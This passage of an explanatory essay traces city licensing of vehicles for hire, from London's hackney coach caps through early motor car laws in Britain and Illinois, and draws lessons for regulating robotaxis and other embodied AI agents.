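# City licensing of carriages, taxis and robotaxis, and its lessons for governing AI agents

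## What does a city do when it licenses a vehicle?

In early October 2026 the Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it as a back-door ban. On 15 October its supporters, who wanted to protect ride-hailing drivers' jobs, got only seven of the nine votes they needed to override him, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

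Cities have argued about vehicles for hire since the 1600s, when these were horse-drawn coaches. They usually regulate them through licences. A licence is official permission, with conditions, that a vehicle, driver or company needs to operate. A single trip can require three licences, one each for the car, the driver and the company that took the booking.

Minneapolis licenses ride-hailing companies, such as Uber and Lyft, which match passengers with drivers of private cars through an app. The city's slide deck *Transportation Network Companies Minneapolis* (2023) lists the terms. A company must pay a fee, carry insurance, and follow rules on how it calculates fares and what data it keeps. Its cars must stay within age and mileage limits and pass inspections, and its drivers must meet a minimum age and pass checks of their driving and criminal records. The listed terms do not limit the number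 of cars.

The rules a cab needs also depend on how the passenger finds it. Someone hailing a cab in the street has no practical way to compare its price or judge its brakes. Someone booking by phone or app can shop around and go back to a firm that served them well. For this reason, British law separates "taxis", which may pick up passengers in the street, from "private hire vehicles", which passengers must book ahead. In *Regulation of taxis and private hire vehicles* (2017), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority supports fare and service rules for taxis but little beyond safety rules for private hire.

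### The instruments inside a licence

"Licence" covers at least eight instruments: an entry cap, a vehicle standard, a driver test, fare control, insurance or a surety bond, a route or area limit, a reporting duty, and the power to suspend. Each addresses a real or at least plausible problem, but can also benefit incumbents, meaning firms or workers already in the trade when a new vehicle or service arrives.

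An entry cap is a legal limit on how many vehicles may hold a licence. The standard argument for a cap is that a cab slows other traffic on busy streets and nobody in it pays for the delay. Frankena and Pautler (1984), in *An Economic Analysis of Taxicab Regulation*, a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission, accepted that the delay is real. They cited an estimate, modelled on Toronto, that a car heading into the city in the morning rush causes delay worth 38 cents a mile. But a cap pushes some riders into private cars, which fill the same roads. A cap removes cabs from quiet districts and quiet hours too, and makes riders wait longer. The OECD/ECMT Transport Research Centre's round table report, *(De)regulation of the Taxi Industry*, also found little evidence that caps make fuller use of the cabs on the road.

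Frankena and Pautler conceded that a cap on cabs can help in one case. Where a regulator keeps fares far too high, as at some airports, extra cabs only lengthen the line of waiting taxis. A cap avoids that waste, but they preferred to lower the fare.

Existing firms can benefit from a cap on licences without any clever strategy, but some cities gave them a further advantage. Around 1970, ordinances in Los Angeles and Chicago offered any new licences to existing firms first, in proportion to the licences they already held.

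Vehicle standards address the crash risk from defects that passengers won't notice at the kerb. Frankena and Pautler reported that cabs have no higher accident rate per mile than other cars, but a cab covers more miles in a year, so each inspection of it prevents more harm. Problems tend to arise when a city moves from testing a car's condition to specifying its design. By 1932, seven American cities required specially built taxis, which makes it harder for a newcomer who owns an ordinary car to enter the trade.

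A driver test may not measure what the city cares about. The Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle licensing best practice guidance* (2023), which advises English councils, gives the example of a council that requires ten years' driving experience because it is worried about collisions. The rule would bar everyone under 27, including people with advanced driving qualifications, but admit a 40-year-old who passed the driving test long ago and has barely driven since. It would also shield existing drivers, most of whom would qualify, from young competitors. The competition authority makes a similar complaint about elaborate navigation exams for private hire drivers.

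The case for fare control rests on a small piece of economics. Suppose every cruising cab charges $10 for a trip and the next empty one is five minutes away. A driver who asks $10.50 keeps the passenger, because few people will wait five minutes to save fifty cents. A driver who offers $9.50 gains nothing, since the passenger would have paid $10. So fares drift upwards, and a ceiling can help. (Some economists reply that a fleet in distinctive colours could build a reputation for low fares and break the pattern.)

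None of this supports a minimum fare, which protects operators from being undercut. Fifteen American cities introduced one in 1932 alone, and a trade journal of the time, quoted by Frankena and Pautler, said the aim was to drive out "the cut-rate cabs". Taximeters stop drivers from inventing a price, but they also make it awkward to sell seats separately to strangers going the same way, which the streetcar and bus companies welcomed.

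An insurance requirement protects people injured by a cab, whose owner may have no money to compensate them. Neither passengers nor pedestrians can check a driver's cover beforehand. A surety bond serves a related purpose by guaranteeing a fixed sum if the licence holder fails to meet an obligation. Insurance requirements favour incumbents when large firms can meet them more cheaply. Texas, for example, let financially sound companies with more than 25 cabs insure themselves, while smaller rivals had to buy a policy.

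Route and area limits ration space on particular streets. At Minneapolis–St. Paul airport, the stated purposes of the Metropolitan Airports Commission's *Commercial Vehicle Ordinance* (2017) include managing traffic on roads with limited capacity and sharing the cost of the facilities. Frankena and Pautler describe limits that protected some operators from competition, such as exclusive rights to a taxi stand, or bans on shared rides that shielded public transport.

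Some cities impose the opposite duty, to serve the whole area at all hours. Los Angeles required cabs to arrive within 15 minutes of a call, but when the city made test calls in 1978, it found compliance of 30 to 80 percent. Such duties often come with a minimum fleet size. New companies needed at least 25 cabs in Atlanta and 50 in Dallas, which ruled out a driver with one car.

Cities require firms to report on their trips because they cannot enforce rules on trips they know nothing about. Minneapolis, for instance, wants data on requests for wheelchair-accessible rides. Without that data, nobody could tell whether disabled passengers get a car. The risk to competition comes mostly from rules about the format of records. The competition authority objects when councils prescribe how a firm must record its bookings, for example in writing, because such rules discourage cheaper methods.

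Every other instrument depends on the power to suspend a licence. The Metropolitan Airports Commission's *Transportation Network Companies Ordinance* (2017) defines suspension as a temporary discontinuance of a licence; revocation ends it. Some economists have defended entry caps by arguing that a firm with a scarce and profitable licence has more to lose and will behave better. Frankena and Pautler were unconvinced. Chicago's cab companies broke rules against refusing passengers and leaving licences idle, yet kept licences worth over $15,000 each. They argued that a bond that the firm forfeits for violations would give the city the same leverage at lower cost. The Chicago case also suggests how the power to suspend can favour incumbents, when a city shows them leniency that a newcomer might not receive.

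### One hundred applicants

Quality licensing means licensing everyone who meets set standards, with no limit on numbers. If 100 people apply to run a cab and 80 pass the city's checks on their cars, insurance and driving records, all 80 get a licence. An entry cap could leave some of those 80 without one.

Under quality licensing, all 80 qualified applicants get a licence. The city tells each of the other 20 why it refused them, and many can fix the fault and reapply. If ten more qualified people apply next month, they get licences too.

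Now suppose the city applies the same tests but issues only 50 licences. Thirty people who passed get no licence, and improving their cars or their driving won't change that. Each cab on the street is no safer than under the first rule, because it passed the same checks. There are fewer cabs, so passengers wait longer or pay more. Some of the 30 may work anyway, without inspection or insurance. New York had about 11,800 fully licensed cabs in 1982, and estimates of the number of other cars doing similar work, some legally and some not, ranged from 8,000 to 40,000.

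The 50 owners with licences earn more than they would without the cap. Suppose an owner needs $200 a day to make the work worthwhile, but takes home $240 because the law keeps out 30 rivals. The extra $40 is economic rent, which is income beyond what it takes to keep the service running. If owners may sell their licences, buyers will pay for that $40 a day. The Department for Transport says licence plates in English districts with caps often sell for tens of thousands of pounds, and takes this as evidence that the caps shut out people who want to enter the trade.

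In practice, a standard that few can meet works as a cap. A test of "public convenience and necessity", under which an applicant must prove that the city needs another cab, can have the same effect. Regulators applying that test commonly refused every applicant. Frankena and Pautler cite a survey of 103 American cities from the early 1980s in which 30 percent had a fixed number of licences and another 25 percent used the necessity test.

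Rent gives incumbents a reason to lobby, which raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Frankena and Pautler thought that American cities had often designed their taxi rules to protect existing cab firms and public transport. But rent alone doesn't show whether a city was captured, because a council that sincerely believed the congestion argument would have created the same $40.

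### Where a city gets the power

Cities usually hold only the powers that a state or nation gives them, and those powers come with conditions. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Local Government Authority* lets cities license small passenger vehicles, but any city that does so must cover driver qualifications, insurance, vehicle safety and periodic inspections. It also forbids cities to bar certain state-registered carriers from trips that cross the city boundary. In England outside London, most councils do not cap taxi numbers. A council may refuse a taxi licence to limit numbers only if it is satisfied that there is no significant unmet demand, and it may have to defend that judgement in court.

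Preemption is the rule that a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. It can remove a city's power over a whole subject or just its power to use one regulatory tool. The US Congress, for example, blocked attempts to impose entry limits and taximeters in Washington, D.C.

New kinds of vehicles often arrive before anyone has decided which level of government should regulate them. Frank Douma of the Humphrey School of Public Affairs told the Star Tribune that Minnesota law is "silent, essentially" on driverless cars (*Driverless taxis in Minneapolis*). State legislators tried to set rules in the spring of 2026. Under a draft before the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026), operators would have applied to the state's commissioner of public safety for a permit, listing each vehicle, whether it would run without a human driver, and its operational design domain, the conditions in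 which its makers intend it to drive itself. The effort failed, which left Minneapolis to act without clear authority. Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson called the city's ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us", MPR News reported in *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

### Machines that act in the street

A robotaxi, like a delivery robot, is an embodied AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts in physical space through a machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) places such systems where two older categories overlap. Classical industrial robots have bodies but little autonomy or capacity to reason. Software-only agents, such as a virtual assistant that answers messages and makes bookings, can have a lot of both but have no body.

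Software agents can do serious damage, but an embodied agent can also hit a person directly, and its sensors can collect data as it moves around on people who never chose to deal with it. Perlo and colleagues stress physical harm in particular because it can be immediate and irreversible.

It also changes what a city can do, so the history of vehicle licensing bears more closely on embodied agents than on software ones. Most of the eight instruments depend on officials being able to find the thing they regulate. An inspector can count cabs, read a plate, test the brakes and keep a car off the road, and the people at risk are mostly on the city's own streets. A software agent may run as thousands of copies in a data centre in another country, and harm someone who has never been near the city or the data centre. Insurance and reporting duties might carry over to software agents fairly well,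 but a route limit has no obvious equivalent.

Some parts of vehicle licensing do not suit even robotaxis. Driver tests are designed for a human driver with a record, and annual inspections are designed for a machine that stays much the same between visits. Perlo and colleagues argue that systems with high autonomy and continuous learning are hard to test for safety with existing methods, and that current rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks.

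## Why did London limit its hackney coaches, and why did it stop?

A hackney coach was a four-wheeled coach for hire, usually with two horses. The first ones in London waited at inns. In the 1630s a former sea captain named Baily dressed his drivers in livery, told them to wait at the Maypole in the Strand, and set their fares for trips around town. Other coachmen soon joined them. A clergyman of the time wrote that "Everybody is much pleased with it," as quoted in Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor*.

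The watermen who rowed passengers along the Thames opposed hired coaches. John Taylor, a waterman and poet, did not object to the private coaches of people of rank, but he called the hired ones a "caterpillar swarm" that took the watermen's fares every day. His pamphlet against coaches came out in 1623, according to *Hide, and be Hidden, Ride and be Ridden*, a study of the coach in that period. He also opposed the sedan chair, a covered seat that two men carried on poles.

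In January 1636 Charles I banned hired coaches from London and Westminster unless they were travelling at least three miles out of town. His *Proclamation for the restraint of the multitude, and promiscuous use of Coaches* gave several reasons. Coaches got in the way of the king, the queen and the nobility. They broke up the paving and made the streets dangerous, and their horses drove up the price of hay. The proclamation set no limit on numbers. (Its printed date is 1635, because the English year then began in March. That is one reason why later histories disagree about dates.)

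The ban suited the watermen, who competed for these short trips. The History of London's *Thames watermen and ferries* credits Taylor and the Watermen's Company with a rule that carriage journeys had to end at least two miles from the river, and says it lasted 35 years. This is hard to reconcile with the other records. The proclamation does not mention the Thames, and by 1654 the City was setting official coach fares between Temple Bar and Westminster, both close to the river.

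### From a ban to a number

Later histories report that Charles relented in 1637 and allowed 50 coachmen. The record is clearer from June 1654, when Oliver Cromwell's government set a limit of 200 coachmen, 300 coaches and 600 horses. *An Ordinance for the Regulation of Hackney-Coachmen in London* (British History Online) contains both the limit of 200 coachmen and the limit of 300 coaches, which some histories describe as a rise from 200 to 300.

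Existing coachmen had a large say in who could join the trade. The ordinance named thirteen of them, who were to nominate 200 more, and the City's Court of Aldermen would choose 187 from that list. The aldermen could pick other people, but the trade also drew up the shortlist whenever a place fell vacant. Twelve of the thirteen then became overseers of the trade, appointed to inspect everyone else's coaches. Coachmen who did not get a place had until 25 December to sell their coaches and horses.

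In October 1660, after the monarchy returned, Charles II issued *A Proclamation To Restrain the Abuses of Hackney Coaches*. He called the coaches a "common Nuisance" and forbade them to wait in the street for customers, who would have to go to the stables instead. The proclamation again set no limit on the number of coaches.

This hurt some coachmen much more than others. In *The humble Petition of the ancient Hackney-Coachmen of London*, long-established coachmen told Parliament that innkeepers with coaches in the middle of the city were getting all the work, while poorer men with stables on the outskirts got none. They said more than 1,000 coaches had been working at once, and blamed this on wealthy owners and tradesmen from outside the trade. They asked for a limit of about 400 coaches and for a company of experienced coachmen with power to make rules. The petition is undated, but the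 order they complained about matches the one from 1660.

In 1662 Parliament set the limit at 400 coaches. The *Streets, London and Westminster Act 1662* gave priority to long-established coachmen, their widows, and coachmen who had suffered for the royal cause. It excluded anyone with another trade and allowed nobody more than two coaches. The coachmen got most of what they wanted, except a company of their own.

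The limit of 400 coaches looks like it was written for incumbents. But most of the Act deals with sewers, paving and rubbish, so it is also plausible that Parliament took the figure from the coachmen because nobody else had offered one.

### What a licence required

Every coach had to carry its own mark, usually a number, so that passengers could identify it in a complaint. Horses had to stand at least 14 hands high, or four feet eight inches. A coachman could charge at most ten shillings for a twelve-hour day, or eighteen pence for the first hour and a shilling for each hour after that. If he overcharged or refused a trip, he forfeited ten shillings. The ten-shilling daily maximum was already in place in 1654 and was unchanged in vLex's *Stamps Act 1710*.

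Each coach was also charged £5 a year towards paving, or £2,000 for the full 400 coaches. This addressed the complaint about broken streets fairly directly, and it did not depend on a cap. A hundred more coaches would have done more damage, but they would also have brought in another £500 for repairs.

To keep coaches from blocking the streets, the City also limited how many could wait in one place. Under the Court of Aldermen's *Rules, Directions and By-Laws* of 1654 and 1655, only ten could wait at the Old Exchange, two in Guildhall Yard and twenty in Holborn. The fine for exceeding the number was two shillings and sixpence. Overseers could inspect coaches and horses four times a year or more. An owner who refused an inspection or ignored a warning paid a fine the first two times and lost his place in the trade the third.

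The cap was much harder to enforce than the other rules. The 1662 Act fined any commissioner who licensed coaches above the limit £100 for each extra coach, but that did nothing about unlicensed coaches. After the Act expired, the City adopted the same limit of 400 as a by-law. In 1692 only about 160 coachmen complied. Others ran three, four or five coaches each, and the total reached about 1,000, according to *The Right of the City of London*, a statement of the City's side of the dispute. The City had an interest in making the problem sound bad, but the low penalties it describes help to explain the failure. A coachman who blocked a street paid at most five shillings, half a day's hire.

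### Licences for sale

In 1694, during a war with France, Parliament passed a new Act to raise more money from the cap. It increased the limit to 700 coaches and charged £50 for each licence, then £4 a year after that. Crown accounts on British History Online show that the £50 fees brought in £35,000 in a single quarter, of which all but £500 reached the Exchequer.

Within months, coachmen were complaining to the House of Commons that the commissioners had turned them away and given licences to footmen, tradesmen and "gentlewomen". The Commons committee's report, in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, describes a market in licences. Edward Smith, a long-established coachman whom the commissioners had refused, was renting a licence from a porter for eight shillings a week. Others paid between seven shillings and sixpence and nine shillings. Buyers reported paying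 £65 to £85 for a licence officially priced at £50. One licence was in the name of William Medcalf of "St. Paul's Grave", Holborn, a parish that did not exist.

A licence let at eight shillings a week brought in almost £21 a year. After paying the yearly £4, a holder could recover the original £50 in about three years without owning a horse. This income was economic rent, and the same mechanism later made New York's taxi permits expensive.

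Most of the witnesses wanted licences themselves, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but some of the evidence did not depend on their word. The commissioners accepted a list of about twenty licence holders who had never been hackney coachmen. A Mrs Pawlet, who had a room above the commissioners' office, had signed an agreement to rent out a licence for eight shillings and sixpence a week. She admitted taking money to obtain licences and writing to two of the commissioners on behalf of applicants. The commissioners denied profiting from it.

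The committee concluded that several commissioners had taken bribes, and the House sent that finding back with an order to distinguish between them. (The petitioners' own lawyer conceded that he had no charge to make against one commissioner, Mr Ashurst.)

Coachmen had begun to treat licences as property even earlier. In *The Case of many Coachmen in London and Westminster*, an undated pamphlet from the time of the 1662 Act, a group of them insisted that a licence lasted for life and that yearly renewal was only a way to find out who had died. They argued that nobody would pay for a coach, horses, stables and fodder if the licence lasted only a year. The commissioners had taken licences away from sixteen men, some of whom threatened to sue anyone who bought one of those licences.

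Drivers also evaded the 1694 limit. Long-distance stage coaches needed a different licence, and some of these allowed travel to a named town "and elsewhere". Drivers used that phrase to carry passengers within London. The accounts show between 359 and 373 stage-coach licences in the first year, so if even a minority were used this way, they could have added noticeably to the 700 hackney coaches. In the same year the Crown collected fines from only 20 people for driving without a licence.

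From 1715 the limit was 800 coaches, and the Crown charged five shillings a week for each. That was well over half the rent for a licence in 1695, so the Crown now took much of the gain that had gone to footmen and go-betweens. The accounts for 1716–17, in British History Online's *Declared Accounts* (1960), show £10,400 from coaches.

Sedan-chair operators had a separate cap and a much lower charge of ten shillings a year. The Act of 1710 allowed 200 chairs and gave established chairmen the same first claim on licences that the coachmen had. By 1716 there were 300 licences, which brought in only £150.

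The Crown collected £13 a year for each coach, so it had a good reason to want more of them. In 1768 Parliament raised the limit to 1,000. London was growing quickly, so such increases may also have reflected demand. But a government that cared only about clear streets would probably have been slower to raise the limit.

### Throwing the trade open

Some accounts put the final limit at about 1,300 coaches by 1815, but a former coachman told Mayhew it was 1,200, which is also the figure in the Act that ended the limit. He admitted that the system was "a monopoly that shouldn't have been allowed", and remembered taking 30 shillings a day all year round and £16 to £18 a week in the summer season.

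In the 1820s a lighter and faster carriage, the two-passenger cabriolet or "cab", began to take customers from the coaches. Cabs needed licences too, and the commissioners handed them out much as their predecessors had in 1694. In an 1827 speech recorded in Hansard's *Hackney-Coaches And Cabriolets*, a member of Parliament described a wine merchant who owned eighteen or twenty cabs and let each for about 24 shillings a day. The member also said that it cost £12,000 to collect £69,000 in licence revenue.

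By July 1831 the licensing system had few supporters left in the Commons. Joseph Hume complained that the commissioners gave cab licences to rich men ten or twelve at a time, and that a poor man could get one only by paying a rich man more than the government had charged. Another member said the coaches were in a "most disgraceful state" and the fares exorbitant. Lord Althorp, speaking for the government, agreed that the trade should be open, according to Hansard.

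The coach owners warned that letting stage coaches pick up passengers in town would ruin them and block the streets with constant stoppages. Althorp replied that free competition tended to prevent harm, but promised a gradual change. Colonel Sibthorp, who had spent £25 on fares in six weeks, told the House that the filth of the coaches was as likely as anything to bring cholera to London (Hansard).

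The *London Hackney Carriage Act 1831* kept a limit of 1,200 carriages until 5 January 1833, with preference for existing licence holders, and then removed it. The Act retained numbered plates, set fares, the power to revoke a licence, and the duties, which the Stamp Office now collected. The government could drop the cap without giving up this income, and would collect more as the number of carriages grew.

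The coachmen did badly out of the change. Mayhew's informants said that many died in workhouses, and one said that plenty would have transferred their plates to a cab if they could have. But cabs were already taking the coachmen's customers before the limit ended, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from open entry.

Complaints about traffic continued. In March 1834 Alderman Wood told the Commons that at least 1,800 stage coaches, omnibuses, cabs and similar vehicles passed through Cheapside in a day, and another member said it was sometimes almost impossible to cross the street. Wood wanted to license drivers instead of owners, but Hume preferred to hold the owner responsible, because a driver had nothing to lose but his weekly wages (Hansard). In July the House voted 41 to 21 against taking Wood's bill any further.

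### The Knowledge

Over the next thirty years London began to license cabs and drivers on quality. The *London Hackney Carriages Act 1843* required drivers to show they were fit and of good behaviour. Under the *London Hackney Carriage Act 1853*, the police had to certify a carriage as fit before its owner could get a licence, and they could suspend the licence if the carriage or horses fell below standard. The City still decided where cabs could wait and how many could wait there. Other towns kept more discretion over numbers, because the *Town Police Clauses Act, 1847* allowed local commissioners to license as many carriages as they thought fit.

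Since 1865 London's cab drivers have also had to pass the Knowledge, an exam on the city's streets and landmarks. Preparing for it normally takes years, according to London Museum's *Hailing the history of London's black cabs*, and many candidates learn the routes by riding around on mopeds.

The test helps protect visitors, who can't tell a direct route from a long one and pay more for the long one where the fare depends on distance. A driver who knows the streets can't blame a detour on ignorance. But the test doesn't stop drivers from taking a long route on purpose, and it doesn't measure how safely they drive.

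The Knowledge also protects drivers who have already passed it. Unlike a cap, it permanently excludes nobody, and a driver can't sell a pass to someone else. But the years of study put off many people who would make good drivers, and those who pass have a reason to oppose an easier test. They gain the taxi's exclusive right to pick up passengers in the street, which Jessop's *A Practical Guide to Hackney Carriage Licensing in London* describes as highly cherished by the trade and the source of many of its disputes with Uber.

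Satellite navigation has weakened the case that passengers need drivers to have the Knowledge, since a phone can now find the route and show the passenger if the driver leaves it. The number of licensed black cabs fell from 22,200 in 2013 to 16,847 in February 2025, while the number of private hire vehicles rose from 49,900 in 2013 to 89,600 in 2023. The Knowledge may have contributed to the fall in cabs by making new drivers scarce, but competition from ride-hailing would have reduced the number of cabs under almost any test.

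### Nobody counted

In two centuries of limits, nobody seems to have compared injuries or journey times before and after a change in the number of coaches. Complaints about traffic are poor evidence of what the limits did, because people complained under every regime. In 1657, when the law limited coaches to 300, the City's Common Council said that carriages, coaches and carts were clogging Cheapside. *Streets* (Griffiths, 2009) also describes a Venetian ambassador stuck there behind twenty carts, which no limit on coaches would have removed. Wood's figure of 1,800 vehicles in 1834 comes with no earlier count for comparison, and it includes omnibuses, which were new.

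Evidence on quality is no better. Mayhew's old coachman admitted the horses had improved since his day, but attributed this to the end of the wartime demand for cavalry. Another coachman thought the men had got worse.

The financial records are much stronger. They show what the Crown charged for a licence and what coachmen paid to rent one, and the gap between the two is good evidence that the cap made licences valuable to people who had never driven a coach. The case for removing the cap in 1831 rested largely on that and on the coaches' condition. We can't tell from this history whether the cap ever made the streets clearer or safer, or whether removing it made traffic worse.

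## How did cities regulate the first motor cars, and why did states take over?

London stopped limiting its hackney coaches in 1833. By the 1860s Parliament was arguing about horseless vehicles called traction engines, heavy steam engines that hauled loads by road and powered farm machinery. Contractors moved them from farm to farm along narrow lanes, where the engines frightened horses and sometimes left no room to pass.

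An Act of 1861 allowed road locomotives to travel at 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns, with a crew of at least two. It also let the Home Secretary restrict them where local authorities complained of danger. By 1865 he had limited them to night hours in several districts, usually from 10 or 11 p.m. until 6 or 7 a.m. (Hansard). Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the engines up if such a rule were enforced against him, because it was so hard to get them into the fields in the dark (Hansard).

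The Locomotives Act 1865 seems to have been a compromise. It pleased the farmers by abolishing the Home Secretary's power, but it also cut the speed limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and raised the minimum crew to three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, and help horses past.

MPs debated at length how far ahead this person should walk. The Commons first voted 90 to 32 for no more than 60 yards, and one member said that a man 100 yards in front might as well be in the next parish. Lord Carnarvon then pointed out that "no more than sixty" would allow five yards, which was too close to warn anybody. In the version he was criticising, the man signalled with his hand rather than a flag, which came later.

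The debates mostly count against the common account, given in The Independent, that the Act resulted from "intense lobbying" by carriage operators and railways. Supporters described it as a bill for agriculture, and Mr Greenwood tried to block it at its third reading because it would let engines onto every kind of road (Hansard). Horse carriers did have a motive to lobby, since Lord Caithness claimed that engines hauled goods at a tenth of the cost of horses, and they may have done so in private. But anyone who wanted to keep engines off the roads had little reason to replace the 1861 law, which its critics said had already almost stopped their use.

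Towns gained some of the power the Home Secretary lost. They could set their own speed limits of up to 2 miles an hour, according to the Divisional Court's *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904). From 1878 counties could also charge up to £10 a year to license engines not used solely for farming. Under the *Locomotives Act 1898*, an owner licensed in one county could be charged up to £5 more to use the engine in another. Commercial Motor's *Highway Bridges* complained in 1905 that some authorities put up restrictive notices on nearly all their bridges.

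### Did the red flag hold back the British car?

In 1878 Parliament stopped requiring the red flag, but someone still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead of the vehicle, and the speed limits remained. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules, but limited them to 14 miles an hour and required them to carry a bell, and a lamp after dark. Motorists marked the change with a run from London to Brighton, which many people still wrongly think celebrated the end of the red flag. Montgomery traces that mistake in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*.

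The requirement to have someone on foot was a bigger problem for car makers than the requirement to carry a flag. Until November 1896, anyone who drove a light car legally needed two companions, one of them on foot, and had to go at walking pace. This probably put off most buyers. But petrol cars date only from the mid-1880s, so the law could have held them back for only about a decade. Britain's first car-manufacturing group registered in November 1895, a year before the rules changed, and campaigned for the change. British engineers also had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, which gave them less reason to work on petrol engines.

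The law probably delayed British sales of petrol cars by a few years. It may have done more harm to steam carriages. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, found that the number of road steamers grew faster once the 1861 Act gave them legal recognition. A limit of 4 miles an hour made it pointless to build a fast passenger steamer, and we don't know what engineers would have built without it.

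The 1896 Act did not relax the speed limits for heavy engines. Limits of 4 and 2 miles an hour still applied to them in 1916, according to Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*.

### Chicago examines its drivers

American lawmakers also began by limiting speed. In 1906 the median state speed limit for city driving was 10 miles an hour (Norton 2007, *Street Rivals*), and local authorities often set lower limits. Indiana's limit was 8, and by 1919 the state had raised it only to 10.

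Chicago went further in June 1902, when its council required everyone who drove a car in the city to pass an examination before a board and get a licence as an "automobile operator". Driving without one carried a fine of $5 to $25. The ordinance also covered speed, brakes, lamps, and a bell or gong. A year later the council required number plates.

The argument for plates was that police on the street could not catch a speeding car, so they needed a number large enough to read as it drove away. In the Illinois Circuit Court's *Slade v. City of Chicago* (1903), Judge Murray Tuley accepted this reasoning and refused to block the city's plate requirement. The drivers who sued had also argued that any intelligent person could operate a car. Tuley was unconvinced, remarking that cars often broke down in the street and that accidents were frequent.

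Albert Banker, a car dealer who also drove for pleasure, challenged the examination more successfully. He sued on behalf of himself and about 1,500 other Chicago motorists, and in February 1904 the Illinois Appellate Court ruled in his favour in *City of Chicago v. Banker* (1904).

The court started from the city's charter, in which the state legislature had listed the occupations that Chicago could license. Under the usual rule of interpretation, listing some occupations excluded the rest. Banker did not carry passengers for hire, so his was not an occupation the city could license. He was just using the street. The Illinois Supreme Court had already called that a right in a case about bicycles, when it struck down a Chicago licence for private vehicles. Because a licence grants a privilege, the city could not sell people one for something they already had a right to do.

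The ruling was narrow. The judges said that Chicago could limit a car's speed and require gongs and brakes. They did not consider whether the examination made drivers safer, or decide what the city could require of people who drove for hire. The legislature could also have given Chicago the power it lacked.

### From the city to the state

Instead, the Illinois legislature took most of the subject over. It had already passed a state speed law in 1903, which the reporters of the Banker case said "seems to have been much overlooked". In 1907 it required owners to register their cars with the Secretary of State, cancelled existing city ordinances on the use of cars, and stopped cities from passing new ones. In 1911 it spelled out what cities could not do. They could not require a second number plate or a second licence for a private car, set their own speed limits, or close a road to cars while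 other vehicles could use it. (Cemeteries could still keep cars out. Park authorities could set speed limits, but not lower ones for cars than for other vehicles.)

The Illinois Supreme Court's *City of Chicago v. Francis* (1914) gives the main reason states took over. Charles Francis had been convicted under Chicago's vehicle-licence ordinance, which required a city number plate on his own car. The judges observed that almost any motorist would pass through several towns in a few hours, and that if Chicago could demand a plate, so could every village in Illinois. A drive through five towns could have meant five plates and five sets of rules. Horse-drawn traffic had caused less of this problem because most of it stayed close to home.

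Motor clubs around the country lobbied for uniform state laws. The judgments explain the Illinois acts by the needs of long-distance drivers, so it is hard to tell from them how much the clubs influenced the acts. Motorists' lawsuits clearly had some influence, since the court thought the legislature had the earlier cases in mind when it rewrote the law in 1911.

State revenue does not explain Illinois's first step, the 1907 act, because registration cost only $2, which the Illinois Supreme Court called merely nominal. Cities were raising more substantial sums from vehicles. Chicago had a "wheel tax", whose proceeds went into a separate fund for streets, and the court upheld it in *Harder's Fire Proof Storage & Van Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). The 1911 act capped city charges on the owner of a private car at $10 a year, or $20 for a car with more than 35 horsepower. A city could not avoid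 the cap by calling the charge a licence, and the court struck down an annual licence fee in *Lincoln v. Dehner* (1915).

Cities kept their power over trucks and vehicles for hire. Fred Kluever, a chauffeur for a Chicago livery company, already had a state licence when police arrested him for carrying a passenger without a city one. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld his $5 fine and the city's licensing exam in *City of Chicago v. Kluever* (1913). Chicago could therefore test hired drivers, though it could not test owners driving the same kind of car.

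This line had a practical basis, since cabs and trucks worked mostly within one city. It also left cities with the power they later used against jitneys, the private cars that began carrying passengers for small fares around 1915. It made less sense as a safety rule. Justice Cartwright wrote in Kluever's case that motor vehicles were a menace unless competent people drove them, and this was just as true when private owners were driving.

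### What uniform rules cost

Under state regulation, motorists needed only one registration and one plate, and the rules did not change at every town boundary. Police could trace a car's number anywhere in the state.

Cities lost the power to slow cars on crowded streets. Cartwright complained that the 1911 act stopped Chicago from setting a limit below ten miles an hour for private cars, even at crossings full of people. Registration also replaced an examination, but it only identified the owner and did not test whether the owner could drive.

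Local enforcement also had problems, because towns and counties kept the fines. After a new California law restricted speed traps in 1923, traffic complaints filed by officers in one county fell from between 30 and 50 each weekend to at most a dozen. The county expected to lose $2,000 to $3,000 a month, according to a newspaper report in the archive YoreAnaheim. A local marshal, who had an interest in the matter, said that drivers were speeding more than ever. The drop in complaints could mean that officers were no longer catching dangerous drivers, or that they had stopped fining harmless ones.

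### Cincinnati votes on a speed governor

Norton told 99% Invisible in *The Modern Moloch* that motor vehicles were killing about 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year by 1923, and that three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. He estimates that well over 210,000 people died in the 1920s, three or four times the toll of the 1910s. These totals don't separate the effect of faster driving from the effect of many more cars on the road.

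In 1917 Cincinnati limited cars to 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas, and told pedestrians to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. Police arrested a schoolteacher, Ella Bright, for crossing the wrong way after she got off a streetcar. Drivers mostly ignored the speed limits, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*.

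In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, proposed that every car operating in the city have a governor, a device that limits an engine's speed. The governor would shut the engine off at 25 miles an hour. The device was attractive because it did not depend on police catching speeders. About 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for the proposal.

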